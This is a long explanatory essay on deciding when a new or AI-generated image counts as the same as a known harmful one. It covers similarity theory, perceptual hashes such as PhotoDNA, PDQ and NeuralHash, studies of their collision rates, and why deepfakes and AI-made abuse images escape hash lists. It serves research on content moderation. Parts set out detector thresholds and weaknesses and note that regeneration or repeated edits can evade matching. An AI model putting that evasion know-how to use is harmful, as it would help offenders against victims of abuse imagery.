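# When a generated variant counts as the same harmful artifact

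## What it means for two outputs to be the same

Online platforms, courts and AI developers often have to decide whether a new image, text or design is the same as one already judged harmful or forbidden, called the reference item. Generative models, the AI systems that create text, images or designs on request, make this harder because they produce variants, which are outputs that differ from a reference item but may still count as the same for some purpose.

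Suppose someone posts a sexual deepfake, an AI-generated image of a real woman in a scene that never happened. She reports it and the platform takes it down. The next day, the same person runs the model again and posts an image with the same face and pose, but in a hotel room instead of on a beach. Almost none of its pixels match the old image, but a friend who saw both would probably say that the same picture is back, and very little has changed for the woman.

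### Files, pictures and counts

Part of the difficulty is an old ambiguity, which Liebesman illustrates in *Types and Tokens* with a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four words if we count every inscription and two if we count distinct words, and both answers are correct. Each inscription is a token, a particular thing in a particular place. The word that several inscriptions share is a type. The philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced these terms in 1906, observing that a printed page holds about twenty instances of "the" although English has only one such word.

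A file on a server is a token in this sense, and the picture that a thousand files share is a type. The platform in the example deleted a token. The regenerated image is another token, but whether it belongs to the same type remains open.

"Same" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* distinguishes numerical identity, which holds only between a thing and itself, from qualitative identity, which means sharing properties and comes in degrees. Two poodles have more qualitative identity than a poodle and a Great Dane. Two files are never numerically identical, so anyone who calls them the same image must mean that they share something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002), an airline may count one person as two passengers. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases show that identity itself is relative, but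 that dispute doesn't matter here. Anyone comparing two outputs should therefore ask "the same what?" The two deepfakes are different files, arguably different pictures, and depictions of the same woman.

Any count of harmful images depends on when two images are treated as the same. In *Paris Hilton*, an opinion article for Newsweek, the media personality Paris Hilton (2026) put the number of sexually explicit deepfakes of her found online at more than 105,000 and the number since removed at more than 74,000, or about 70%. Hilton gives no rule for when two deepfakes count as one, and the choice of rule can greatly change the percentage removed. If one picture has 91 copies online and nine others have a single copy each, a platform that deletes all 91 copies has removed 91% of the copies (tokens) and 10% of the distinct pictures (types).

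### Why close matches do not form groups

To count types, one has to sort the tokens so that each falls into exactly one group. Any equivalence relation does this because it is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if A is related to B, then B is related to A) and transitive (if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C). "Has exactly the same bytes as" is an equivalence relation. So is "shows the same person as", if each image shows just one person.

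Much of the software that compares images computes a distance, a number that is zero for identical items and grows as they diverge, and reports a match when the distance is at or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30. Image B is an edit of image A, at distance 20 from A. Image C is an edit of B, at distance 20 from B and 40 from A. Then A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

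Small edits can add up to a large change, but they don't have to. Suppose each image is described by a long row of yes-or-no features, and the distance between two images is the number of features on which they differ. If one edit flips 20 features of image A to produce B, and a second flips 20 others to produce C, then C differs from A on 40. If the second edit had instead undone the first, C would be the same as A. The sizes of the edits therefore set only an upper limit on the total change. For any distance on which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, *n* edits of size *s* can move an image at most *n* × *s* from where it began.

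In practice, repeated generation tends to move a picture steadily away from the original, even when the user wants no change. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked the image model Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica of a picture, then fed each output back in for 100 passes. Each pass introduced minor flaws, often too small to see, which built up into visible noise and distorted detail after roughly 5 to 10 passes. One starting picture was a grid of animation-style faces whose eyes blended red, orange, purple and blue. The model soon kept only the red and blue, and within five passes every gradient had vanished. The starting pictures were all AI-generated and included no photorealistic human faces, so the pace could differ for a deepfake. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary editing, where every step can look realistic, sometimes indistinguishably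 so, while areas that weren't meant to change drift towards the textures the generator tends to produce.

A platform can compare every upload in such a chain with A alone, but then B matches and C does not, so anyone willing to edit twice can evade the check. Comparison with the original does expose drift, which is why *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds an editing method around it. The method anchors each change to the source image and leaves everything outside the permitted region bit-for-bit identical to the source.

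The platform could instead add every match to its list, so that B becomes a reference item and C matches it. If it keeps doing this, sameness becomes transitive, but the group of matching images has no natural limit. Ten matches, each 30 away from the last, can lead to an image 300 away from A, and a gradual enough cross-fade will connect any two photographs.

Instead of comparing pairs, the designers could divide the whole range into fixed cells, much as rounding does. If one cell runs from 0 to 29 and the next from 30 to 59, every item falls into exactly one class, but 29 and 30 count as different while 0 and 29 count as the same. Every way of dividing the range has this problem, because a transitive test that counts each pair of neighbours in a chain as the same must also count the two ends as the same. A test that distinguishes the ends must therefore either be non-transitive or separate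 some neighbours at an arbitrary border.

### Goodman's objection

All of this takes the distance between outputs for granted, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought nobody was entitled to do. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", Goodman (2020) argued that calling two things similar has no definite meaning until one names the respect in which they are alike.

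If sharing one property were enough to make two things similar, everything would be similar to everything, because any two things share some property. Requiring them to share every property would mean that nothing is similar to anything else, since no two things do. Counting shared properties does not help either, if a property is just the set of things that have it. In a world of *n* things, 2^(*n*−2) sets contain both members of a given pair, because each of the other *n*−2 things can be in or out. Every pair therefore shares the same number of properties and comes out equally similar.

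This counting step is the easiest to resist because it treats any arbitrary collection as a property, and few people would accept that a suitcase and the moon are alike because both belong to the set containing just those two things. But anyone who counts only the important properties has to say which ones are important, and Goodman replies that this changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport desk, the pilot cares about a suitcase's weight and the passenger about its destination. Similarly, suppose one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

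Goodman also denied that two tokens belong to the same type because they look alike. A lower-case "a" may look more like a "d" than like a capital "A", yet "a" and "A" are the same letter. The regenerated deepfake could likewise be the same artifact as the original even if the two look different.

In another of Goodman's examples, one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, the first and second of three generated images might show the same face, the second and third the same room, and the first and third the same pose. A reviewer who finds that every pair matches has therefore not established that all three depict any one thing.

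Goodman added that once someone specifies the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that two images are similar in that they show the same woman just means that both show her.

Psychology offers the best reply to Goodman's complaint that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) took the complaint seriously but pointed out that specifying the respects in which two things are similar is not enough, because most judgements of similarity rest on several properties that have to be combined into a single verdict. Studies of how people categorise things suggest that they multiply matches and mismatches rather than add them. Suppose two images score 1 for agreement on pose, lighting and background, but 0.2 on the face. The average is 0.8 and the product is 0.2, so with a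 cut-off of 0.5 the images count as the same if the scores are averaged but not if they are multiplied.

Medin and colleagues also held that similarity varies in an orderly way, and cited experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky. When people chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%, because Poland had drawn attention to political systems and Norway drew it to geography. The shift is predictable, which supports the defenders of similarity. But its size should worry anyone who uses human judgement as the standard for near-duplicates, meaning variants that a person would take for the reference item at a glance, because that judgement could well depend on which other pictures the person has just seen.

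Goodman seems right that facts about two images can't settle whether they are the same until somebody says what the comparison is for, and this is the point that matters most for harmful outputs. Medin and colleagues are right that stating the purpose still leaves a good deal to decide.

### The parts of a test and its two errors

A working test of sameness fills in Goodman's blank with four choices. In symbols, a new output *x* matches a reference item *r* when

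d(f(*x*), f(*r*)) ≤ *t*.

Here *r* is whatever somebody has already judged. The function *f* turns each item into a representation that keeps some features and discards the rest, so it determines which features two items can be compared on. The distance *d* combines the remaining differences into one number. The threshold *t* is the largest distance that still counts as the same. (Some tests use a similarity score instead, and the threshold is then the smallest score that counts.) *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes image scanning in these terms, with a reference list, a digest of features, a function that compares two digests, and a preset threshold. The digest is a perceptual hash, a short code designed to change little when an image changes little to the eye.

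A test can produce a false match (false positive), which treats two different items as the same, or a missed match (false negative), which fails to connect two items that are the same. Identifying either error requires a judgment made outside the test, because the formula doesn't specify whether the beach and the hotel room should count as one picture.

Raising the threshold can only add matches, so missed matches fall or stay the same, while false matches rise or stay the same. The survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes the same trade-off for perceptual hashes, where making a hash more robust to harmless changes generally makes it less sensitive to small malicious ones. A better representation can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. A poor one can make a correct answer impossible, because no threshold can separate two items if f gives them the same description.

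Sometimes no value of the threshold *t* works. Hilton warns that anyone's prom photos or holiday selfies can become sexual images. Suppose someone makes a deepfake from a holiday selfie and changes only the clothing. The innocent selfie might be at distance 15 from the deepfake, while the regenerated version, with its new background, is at distance 40. Any threshold high enough to catch the regenerated version also catches the selfie. The selfie and the deepfake form a contrast pair, two items that look alike but that a test must tell apart. When a contrast pair is closer together than two versions of the same harmful image, the representation or the distance measure is at fault.

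### Blocking an item and counting items

People use these tests for control, which means acting on a single output, for instance by blocking an upload or carrying out a removal order. They also use them for measurement, which means counting, for instance, how many distinct harmful images a model produced or how often it reproduced a reference item.

A control does not need sameness to be transitive. It compares each new output with the list, so it does not matter to the platform whether B and C also match each other. The consequences of each mistake do matter, and rare mistakes add up. If a platform checks a million innocent uploads and wrongly matches one in 10,000, it flags 100 innocent images. If the same day brings 20 real reposts and the test catches 18, then 100 of the 118 flagged images are innocent. Human reviewers can clear these, but Twenning and colleagues note that such review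 is expensive and hard to scale, and that it cannot recover the harmful images that the test missed. For this reason, they expect companies to aim for very low false match rates.

Counting distinct items requires sorting them into classes, and a threshold alone doesn't determine those classes. In the earlier example of images A, B and C, with a threshold of 30, an evaluator who starts with A groups it with B, leaves C by itself and reports two distinct images. One who starts with B groups all three together and reports one. Neither evaluator made an error, but they used different grouping rules, so their totals mean little unless they publish those rules too.

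Matching errors matter less when counting variants than when removing them, because an evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the count. Suppose a test finds 1,000 matches, and hand-checking a sample suggests that 10% of them are false and that the test misses 20% of true variants. The 900 real matches are then 80% of the true variants, so the corrected total is 1,125. A platform cannot correct its takedowns this way, since one person's wrongly deleted photograph does not offset another person's missed deepfake. The two tasks may therefore call for different thresholds, even with the same software. A platform's threshold was probably chosen to spare innocent uploads, so an evaluator who borrows it will tend to undercount variants unless they correct for the errors.

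## How hash matching decides that two images are the same

Most platforms that block known harmful images use hash matching. Someone reviews an image once and judges it harmful, a program reduces it to a short code (its hash), and the hash is added to a list. The platform then computes the hash of every upload and compares it with the list. The hashing program is *f* in the formula d(f(*x*), f(*r*)) ≤ *t*. Once the list exists, the platform doesn't need the original image, which is very important when the original is illegal to possess.

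### Hashing the file

A cryptographic hash is computed from a file's data, not from what the picture looks like. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical report from the UK communications regulator, explains that the hash is useful because of the avalanche effect, in which changing one pixel of an image or one character of a text produces a hash with no resemblance to the old one. If two files have the same hash, they are for practical purposes the same file. If their hashes differ in even one place, the files differ, but the hashes don't show by how much.

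Cryptographic hashes produce a negligible number of false matches, but they start missing matches as soon as any software re-saves the file. A messaging app that compresses a photograph can change nearly every byte without visibly changing the picture. A hash list would need a new entry for each such version.

Perceptual hashes are deliberately designed without the avalanche effect, so that images that look alike get hashes that are close together. Ofcom stresses that the similarity is between the images, not the things they show. Photographs of different hamburgers may match if they look very similar, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

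### Computing a 64-bit hash

The best-known public method, pHash, turns any picture into 64 bits. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used it in *MONET* to remove duplicates from a collection of images for training image generators. Their program first converts each picture to greyscale, then shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of any size becomes 1,024 brightness values.

Next comes a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites those numbers as a mixture of wave patterns. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the brightness in column *x* and row *y*, both counted from 0 to 31. The strength of the pattern with *u* half-waves across the picture and *v* half-waves down it is, apart from a scaling factor,

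C(*u*, *v*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · cos((2*x* + 1)*u*π/64) · cos((2*y* + 1)*v*π/64),

where the sum runs over all 1,024 pixels. C(0, 0) is just the overall brightness. C(1, 0) is positive when the left half is brighter than the right and negative when the right half is brighter. Larger values of *u* and *v* correspond to finer stripes and checks.

The program keeps only the 64 numbers for which *u* and *v* are both between 0 and 7. The finest pattern left has seven half-waves, so details much narrower than a seventh of the picture hardly affect these numbers. Finally, it finds the median of the 64 numbers and writes 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

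Hash matching compares two hashes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. The strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2.

The hash generally survives ordinary handling because compression and resizing mainly disturb fine detail, which the program has already discarded. Making every pixel 10% brighter multiplies all 64 numbers by 1.1, which leaves their order, and so every bit, unchanged. The bits most likely to change are those whose numbers lie near the median. If the median is 12, for example, the numbers 40, 13 and −5 give the bits 1, 1 and 0. If compression shifts the numbers to 39, 11 and −6 but leaves the median at 12, the bits become 1, 0 and 0, and the new hash is at a distance of 1 from the original. A threshold above zero lets the two images match despite small differences like this.

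### What matches, and what should not

In Aubin and colleagues' examples, images at distance 0 have identical hashes. Images at distance 2 look the same to the eye and differ only in compression or minor pixel changes. Matches at distance 4 are still versions of one image, with slight variations in resolution or colour grading.

But they also found false matches at distance 1. One group is horizontal stripe patterns. Another contains a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a uniform background. A third contains a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card, all centred on white. The shoe and the SD card are closer together than two encodings of the same photograph can be.

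Chance can't explain these cases. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual calculation, which treats the bits of two unrelated hashes as independent coin tosses. On that assumption, two 64-bit hashes differ in at most one bit with probability 65 in 2^64. Aubin and colleagues had a pool of about 121 million images, or about 7 quadrillion pairs, so we would expect about 0.03 such chance matches in the whole pool.

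The bits don't behave like fair coins, though, as the stripes show. In a pattern of perfectly horizontal stripes, brightness doesn't vary from left to right, so every C(*u*, *v*) with *u* above 0 is zero, apart from rounding. That leaves eight numbers. One is the overall brightness, which is always positive, so only seven can change the hash, and all horizontal stripe patterns must share 128 hashes. A small object on a plain background is a less extreme case, but it also has too little large-scale structure to fill 64 bits.

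Aubin and colleagues also note that pHash can miss matches when a change alters a picture's geometry, because the distance between the hashes of the two versions can then be as large as between those of unrelated images. McKeown (2025) notes in *Beyond Hamming Distance* that a threshold can avoid the trade-off between false and missed matches only if the distances between versions of one image never overlap with those between unrelated images.

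### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

The hashes that large companies have built differ from pHash mainly in what they measure and how many bits they keep.

| System | Developer | Length of hash | Usual distance | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft and Dartmouth College | 144 values, or 1,152 bits | Euclidean | None official; researchers have suggested 150 to 175 |
| PDQ | Meta | 256 bits | Hamming | 31 or less |
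| NeuralHash | Apple | 96 bits | Hamming | None official for single images |

PhotoDNA is the most important hash-matching system in practice. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his written testimony to the US Congress, Farid (2019) described developing it with Microsoft researchers to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He credited it with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received in 2018.

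Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs it from the available information. The program apparently shrinks a greyscale version of the image to 26 by 26 pixels and covers it with 36 overlapping squares of 6 by 6 pixels. For each square, it records four sums that measure how strongly brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically. It converts each sum to a value from 0 to 255, so the 36 squares produce the hash's 144 values.

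The Euclidean distance between two such hashes is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. It can't exceed 3,060, so a threshold of 150 is about 5% of the maximum. Two hashes whose values all differ by 12.5 would be exactly 150 apart. Steinebach computed the hashes of 160,000 varied images and found that the values averaged about 64, where an even spread would average 127.5. Because low values are common, unrelated pictures are probably closer together, and the threshold less strict, than the length of the hash suggests.

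PDQ is similar in design to pHash, but it keeps a 16 by 16 block of wave strengths instead of an 8 by 8 one, so its hash has 256 bits. According to software documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of programs in the Go language, PDQ's specification sets the match threshold at a Hamming distance of 31 or less, about 12% of the bits. PDQ also produces a quality score. Ofcom explains that a low score marks images with few features, such as those with large areas of one colour, because these are more likely to match by accident.

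NeuralHash belongs to a different family of hashes, which use a neural network to measure the image. A network trained on many pictures turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that tend to stay stable when the image changes in unimportant ways. The program then reduces each number to one bit. In DinoHash, built by Singhi and colleagues, a network produces 768 features, a statistical step condenses these into 96 uncorrelated ones, and each bit records whether a feature is positive or negative. These bits are harder to interpret than those of pHash. McKeown altered one region of an image at a time and could see which part of an older hash changed, but the changes in NeuralHash looked like noise.

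In 2021, Apple proposed using NeuralHash to scan photographs on users' devices before upload to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices.

### A test on 202,599 faces

For years, the public had little evidence of how accurate these systems were beyond the developers' own claims. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report the most substantial independent test so far in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026). They ran PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and looked for different pictures that matched by accident. They chose faces because faces often appear both in abuse material and on people's phones.

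They first identified at least 4,629 images in the set that duplicated or closely resembled another, so a good hash should match them. They then compared all the hashes and judged by eye whether each match was legitimate or false. They counted the few doubtful matches as legitimate, which favours the software.

The PhotoDNA test used leaked code and thresholds of 150 and 175, the two ends of the range that earlier researchers had recommended, because Microsoft has disclosed neither its distance measure nor its thresholds. At 150, PhotoDNA made one false match and missed 24.1% of the images it should have matched. At 175, it made 32 false matches and missed 17.8%. Earlier work had reported no false matches below a distance of 200, but the first one in this test appeared at 144.

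NeuralHash made 12 false matches and missed 64.7%. The test counted only identical hashes as a match, while Apple's published design also accepts near matches. Allowing near matches would reduce the misses, perhaps by a lot. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reply that it would also add false matches, and they think there are already too many.

(The paper's own counts give slightly higher miss rates than the ones it prints: 24.3% and 17.9% for PhotoDNA and 66.3% for NeuralHash. Nothing below depends on the difference.)

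Blurring the same photographs raised NeuralHash's false matches to 126 with medium blur and 270 with heavy blur, and some groups of five different people shared a single hash. Blurring the face alone produced only 6 false matches, but the miss rate reached 77.3%. A newer version of NeuralHash appeared on Apple's computers around the end of 2023. It again gave 12 false matches on the unblurred faces and did worse than the old version on the blurred sets.

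Neither PhotoDNA nor NeuralHash made any false matches on a separate set of pictures without people, so the problem lies with faces, or at least with this collection of them. The bits of NeuralHash show how it arises. If all 96 bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, one would expect to hash about 2^48 images, or 280 trillion, before two different ones had the same hash. If a bit equals 1 with probability *p*, two images agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 for an evenly split bit and 0.68 for one that equals 1 in 80% of images. On the faces, 30 of the 96 bits equaled 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of images. Multiplying the probabilities of agreement for all 96 bits reduces the expected number to about 2^43.5 images.

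The actual wait was about 2^16, or some 70,000. Most of the gap must come from bits that vary together, which the multiplication doesn't account for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that many pairs of bits varied together on faces and almost none did on the pictures without people. Celebrity portraits have much the same layout, with a bright oval in the middle and hair around it, so a hash that uses most of its bits to describe the layout has few left to distinguish one person from another. The researchers estimate that on unblurred faces the 96-bit NeuralHash discriminates about as well as an ideal hash of 31 bits. The 1,152-bit PhotoDNA is equivalent to an ideal hash of about 34 bits at threshold 150 and 29 at threshold 175.

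### What "1 in 50 billion" counts

Farid told Congress that PhotoDNA had an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated the figure in 2023 as an upper limit on false positives, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it back to Farid's testimony, in which he didn't explain how the figure was obtained. They conclude that PhotoDNA's error rate is many orders of magnitude higher. That may be right, but it depends on what the 50 billion refers to, which Farid didn't specify.

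The false-match rate can be measured per pair of images. A set of 202,599 images contains 202,599 × 202,598 / 2 pairs, or about 20.5 billion. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of false matches gives the rates in the last column.

| Unblurred faces | False matches | Missed matches | False matches per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 24.1% | about 1 in 20 billion |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 17.8% | about 1 in 640 million |
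| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 | 64.7% | about 1 in 1.7 billion |

If the claim refers to pairs, the single false match at threshold 150 doesn't refute it. A true rate of 1 in 50 billion would produce an average of 0.41 false matches in 20.5 billion comparisons, and at least one about a third of the time. The result at 175 is hard to reconcile with that rate, because 32 false matches are nearly 80 times the expected number.

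The false-match rate can also be measured per uploaded image. A platform compares each upload with every entry on its list, so the chance of a false match is roughly the rate per pair multiplied by the length of the list. Ofcom reported more than 5 million hashes on NCMEC's list and just over a million on that of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. With 5 million entries, the rate is about 1 in 4,100 uploads at threshold 150 and about 1 in 130 at 175. For PhotoDNA to achieve a rate of 1 in 50 billion uploads with a list that long, its rate per pair would have to be 1 in 250 million billion. The measured rate at 150 is about 12 million times higher.

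So the same measurement either fits the claim or contradicts it by a wide margin, depending on the reading. The wording favours the second reading. Farid compared the figure with the error rate of an image classifier that was wrong about one time in ten, which is a rate per image. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also report that the number appears in requirements drawn up in 2008 by Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid, under which the chance of misclassifying "an image" could be no more than one in 50 billion. When the interviewer on SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) listed these requirements, Farid answered that any one of them would have been impossible at the time, "and even today". He then said that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so he may not have been talking about matching known images. Still, his answer is hard to reconcile with treating the figure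 as an achievement. Until somebody publishes the test behind the figure, I and probably other readers cannot tell what it measures.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel use a third unit, the share of images in a set that collide with at least one different image in that set. This was about 0.001% at threshold 150 (2 of the 202,599 images). The share grows with the set because each image has more others to collide with. They estimate that among 100 million images it would reach 0.51% at threshold 150 and 16.1% at threshold 175. These percentages would apply to a platform only if its list held 100 million hashes, because platforms compare uploads with the list and not with one another. More uploads therefore produce proportionally more false matches but don't raise the rate.

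Other published figures use different units. Apple put the chance that its system would wrongly flag an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Apple's engineers have said in public talks that the system would flag an account only after about 30 matching images, so the figure describes the whole procedure and can't serve as an error rate for NeuralHash. Steinebach mentions a false positive rate for PhotoDNA of less than 1 in a trillion, claimed in an NCMEC study, and suspects that such a low number combines test results with mathematical assumptions. The unfair coins discussed earlier are a good reason to share that suspicion.

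### Which photographs the test counted as the same

The miss rates also depend on what counts as the same image. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted two images as the same if they looked identical or nearly so to a person. Their examples include exact copies, one photograph under two colour filters, and two photographs of one person in very similar poses. The two photographs in the last example are separate exposures, so compressing or resizing one could not produce the other.

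This could account for much of the disagreement with earlier results. Steinebach tested whether PhotoDNA could match altered copies of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with their originals. Even at a threshold of 100, it matched about 90% of the moderately compressed copies. At thresholds of 150 to 175, earlier researchers reported matching more than 99% of true copies, while the new study found miss rates of 24.1% and 17.8%. These results can both be correct if the earlier researchers counted only copies of a photograph and the new study also counted other photographs from the same shoot.

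If, for illustration, 1,000 of the 1,123 images that PhotoDNA missed at threshold 150 were separate photographs in close poses, leaving those out would give 123 misses among 3,629 images, or 3.4%. (The 1,000 is an invented number.) But a stricter definition would also turn any close poses that PhotoDNA did match from legitimate matches into false ones, so the count of false matches at 150 might rise above one.

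Aubin and colleagues instead treated different frames from the same series as distinct images and kept them, because they wanted variety in their training data. For someone trying to stop the circulation of abuse images, a second frame from the same series is no less harmful than the first. But reviewers may never have seen the second frame, in which case a platform that blocks it is relying on its resemblance to an image they did review.

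### How far the results reach

CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits, and more than 70% of the people in it are white. Real abuse material is surely more varied, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expect that error rates on it may be somewhat lower. They asked organisations with access to such material to help with a test, but had received no positive answer when they submitted the paper. The rates per upload above also assume that both the uploads and the list look like celebrity portraits. A landscape photo would presumably be much less likely to produce a false match.

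The companies did not dispute the findings. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the issues and was investigating solutions. Microsoft began discussing the shortcomings, and according to the paper, the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. That confirms how the hash behaves, but not the thresholds, which remain secret. A company using PhotoDNA with a threshold well below 150 would have fewer false matches and more misses than the study found.

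### Sturdier hashes

Some errors come from the comparison *d* rather than the hash *f*. The Hamming distance counts how many bits differ but ignores which ones. McKeown designed distances that account for bit position, and one of them completely removed a weakness of pHash and PDQ to a particular geometric change without altering the hashes, which already contained the necessary information.

If *f* has lost the information needed to match two images, only a better *f* will help. After removing duplicates with pHash, Aubin and colleagues ran a neural copy detector called SSCD, which describes each image by 512 numbers and scores similarity by the angle between two descriptions. They treated a score above 0.75 as a match and removed another 5.22 million images, including many that pHash had missed because of geometric or colour changes. They also linked matches into chains and kept only one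 image from each. A chain that extends too far removes a few extra pictures. This is acceptable for a training set, but deleting strangers' photographs would not be.

Neural hashes are vulnerable because someone who knows the network can compute small, often invisible changes that push an image across the threshold. Singhi and colleagues train the network on such altered images to counter this. DualShield, the system presented in *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), instead leaves the network unchanged and adds protection around it.

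DualShield has two parts. When a new image arrives, the program adds random noise to it and to the reference image, compares the two, repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. A change that tips one delicate comparison is less likely to tip most of a large number of noisy ones. The method also yields a guarantee. If *σ* is the strength of the noise and *p* a cautious estimate of the share of comparisons that match, then no change to the new image smaller than

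R = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can turn the match into a non-match, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A bare majority of 50% guarantees nothing, while 84% guarantees about one *σ*. The second part of DualShield acts earlier, by slightly altering the reference image before its owner publishes it, so that later copies start out further from the threshold.

Across eight neural hashes, Sun and colleagues found that attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded 98.6% of the time without protection, 43.8% with the noisy comparisons alone and 11.8% with both parts. The guarantee is much weaker than these results, because it covers changes of size 0.3, while the attacks used changes of 40 to 180. The protection also raised SSCD's failure rate on ordinary edits from 0.5% to 23.6%, and for some hashes the alteration before publication left visible traces in the image's texture.

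DualShield's larger gain also depends on having access to the image before anyone publishes it. This suits a photographer guarding against theft but does little for the victim of a deepfake or of recorded abuse, because the offender publishes the image first. The noisy comparisons would still be possible in those cases, but they require hashes of many noisy copies of the reference image, which a platform cannot produce if it holds only one hash per image.

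Any replacement for PhotoDNA would need new hash lists. Ofcom points out that there is no known way to convert a list from one hash function to another, so someone has to hash the original images again. If nobody has kept those images, or keeping them is illegal, the new list must start from nothing.

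## Why generated variants escape lists of known images

Even a perceptual hash that made no errors could find only images that closely resemble something on its list. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated content analysis, notes that matching works best for the kinds of content that people tend to reshare. With a generative model, an offender can make a new picture instead of resharing an old one. The argument that this defeats hash lists has four premises:

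1. A hash list holds only items that somebody has already reviewed.
2. A new variant costs almost nothing to make.
3. Many variants fall outside the threshold of every item on the list.
4. A threshold loose enough to catch them would also catch innocent images.

The argument holds for some variants but not others, mainly because how much a variant differs from the listed images depends on how the offender made it.

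### What a list can hold

The Internet Watch Foundation's list contains 3,224,085 hashes, according to its *All-time hash data*. The charity creates a hash only after assessing an image or video as child sexual abuse. *CaseLinker* (2026), which presents software for analysing reports of internet crimes against children, calls hash systems highly effective at identifying known material but unable to detect new material.

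At StopNCII.org, a database for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the victim instead creates the hash on her own device and submits only the hash, so nobody else can review the picture before it is listed. She can hash an AI deepfake as well as a photograph, even before anyone has posted it. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) put the database at 2 million images in November 2025, 97% more than a year earlier.

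Some lists accept pictures that no reviewer has seen, so the premise about review is too strong. The argument still holds, because somebody needs a copy of a picture to hash it. For example, a woman can list a deepfake that an abuser has sent her, but she has no way to list one he hasn't generated yet.

### How cheap a variant is

According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, simple prompts can produce new abuse images within seconds. At ten seconds each, one computer would make 8,640 images a day, more than the 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that the charity's analysts assessed as realistic child sexual abuse in all of 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation, *Harm without limits*, 2026).

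Offenders often use LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that specialise a general image model. The charity reports that someone can train one to depict a particular child from as few as 20 to 30 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes, on an ordinary computer. Its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others depicted child actors, influencers and sports celebrities. Offenders have also trained LoRAs on images of a woman the charity calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Anyone can download these LoRAs for free.

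The charity's analysts also describe workflows for making this material that need powerful hardware and take months to master, but most of that effort goes into the first picture. Someone with a working setup can make another picture with very little extra work by changing the prompt, or just the random noise from which the model starts.

The charity's best-known finding is the growth in video. Its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, a rise of 26,385%. The percentage is so large mostly because the 2024 count was so small. The charity's total for images and videos was 15,036 over the two years, with about 7,000 in 2024 and 8,000 in 2025, a rise of only about 15%. Still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, which fits the analysts' impression that offenders moved from stills to video as open-source video models spread in 2025.

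The charity warns that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also counts each item separately, so a hundred variations from one custom model presumably add a hundred to the total. The number of reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, a faster increase than in the number of items.

### A repost, an edit and a new image

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) separates techniques that start from an existing picture of a real person from complete synthesis, which may involve no real person. The first group includes face swaps, inpainting (regenerating part of a picture) and style transfer. The important question for a hash list is whether the new upload derives from a picture on the list.

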